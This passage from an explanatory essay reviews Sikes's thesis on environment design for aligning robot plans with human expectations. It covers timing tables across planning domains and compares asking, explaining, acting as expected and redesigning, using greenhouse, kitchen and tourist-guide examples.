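4. Otherwise, exclude that set and try another. When none are left, allow one more change and repeat.

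An upper bound of zero guarantees that every plan leads to the expected state, but it can require drastic changes. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse isn't enough, since the robot could still fetch it. Sikes outlines a version that considers only optimal plans, which would let a designer solve the problem by putting the pail closer. In the kitchen, a designer could move the good leaves within easy reach and throw out the poor ones, but a strict limit of zero would also require removing the ladder.

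### What the tests measured

Sikes tested the algorithm on 125 problems from five planning domains and compared it with a program that tried every possible set of changes. The table gives the range of average times for the five problems in each domain.

| Domain | Design algorithm | Trying every set |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 72 to 118 seconds | 387 to 454 seconds |
| Depot | 36 to 87 seconds | 189 to 453 seconds |
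| Elevator | About 4 seconds | 18 to 20 seconds |
| Logistics | 30 to 33 seconds | 48 to 50 seconds |
| Zenotravel | 5 to 10 seconds | 24 to 41 seconds |

The algorithm was roughly four to five times as fast in four domains and one and a half times as fast in Logistics. Sikes also reports that the final states agreed perfectly in every domain, but the design of the tests guaranteed this. The human model was a copy of the robot model with five facts missing from the initial state, so five changes could always make the two models match. Sikes had also rewritten the goals so that all plans would end in the same state, which left little room for unstated goals.

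A smaller test in the Elevator domain is more informative because a perfect solution wasn't guaranteed. Divergence fell as the number of allowed changes rose from one to five, but both bounds reached zero in only one problem.

The algorithm can also add a missing fact to the human's initial state and count this as a change to the environment. In practice, somebody would have to tell the person that fact, which makes it an explanation. Some physical changes also work only if the person is told about them. A user who doesn't know that the good leaves have moved will still expect the robot to fetch the ladder. Removing the hose, however, works even if the worker never hears about it.

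### Choosing between them

Each approach has a different cost and offers a different guarantee.

| Approach | Cost to the human | What the robot or designer must know | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Answering questions for each task | The robot model and the possible human models | The robot achieves the true goal or finds that it can't |
| Explaining | Understanding the corrections and restating the goal | Both models | The robot's plan looks optimal to the human |
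| Acting as expected | A slower or more expensive result | The robot model and what the human expects | The robot achieves the stated goal in roughly the expected way, if it can |
| Redesigning | None at the time of the request, but someone has to make the changes | Both models and the possible changes | The final state is as close to the expected one as the chosen limit requires |

Asking the person is the only option designed to find out what they want. It makes the most sense when the task is unusual or when people with the same beliefs want different things. The robot can also combine a question with a correction: "I can reach the good leaves with my arm. Do you still want me to climb the ladder?"

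Explaining is better when one false belief affects many requests, since the tourist needs to hear about the metro only once. But a museum with thousands of visitors a day might do better to change its standard route, because an explanation would have to reach every visitor.

Changing the environment suits repeated tasks in a controlled place, especially when a mistake could be dangerous. Small changes can be practical. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes how Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. If removing the greenhouse hose takes an hour and asking a question takes 30 seconds per request, removal saves time after 120 requests. This calculation leaves out the slower watering without the hose, which may matter more than the questions.

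Sikes cites earlier work on design to argue that redesign is much more cost-effective than having the robot ask questions or reason about people's beliefs. But as the thesis describes it, that work compared the one-time cost of design with the repeated cost of explicable behaviour, so it doesn't establish that design costs less than asking.

### One framework, with a shared weakness

All four approaches use the same pair of models, so they fit naturally into one framework. Sikes and Sreedharan describe goal alignment as an extension of human-aware AI that adds questions about hidden objectives. Researchers have combined explicable planning with explanation and with environment design. Sikes leaves combining design with model reconciliation to future work.

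The framework helps compare the approaches, but there is little evidence for using it to choose between them. Chakraborti and colleagues measured the size of explanations and the time needed to find them, Mechergui and Sreedharan counted questions, and Sikes mainly measured running time. A proper comparison would give real people the same tasks under each approach and measure how often they got what they wanted and how much effort it took.

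It would also need to test what happens when the robot is wrong about the person's beliefs, because this can make every approach fail at once. If the guide wrongly assumes that the tourist knows about the metro, it doesn't explain the route and assumes the tourist expects to take it. Crossing the river is then no longer a bottleneck in the guide's version of the human model, so the guide doesn't ask about it. A designer using the same model would find nothing to change, and the tourist would still miss the river.
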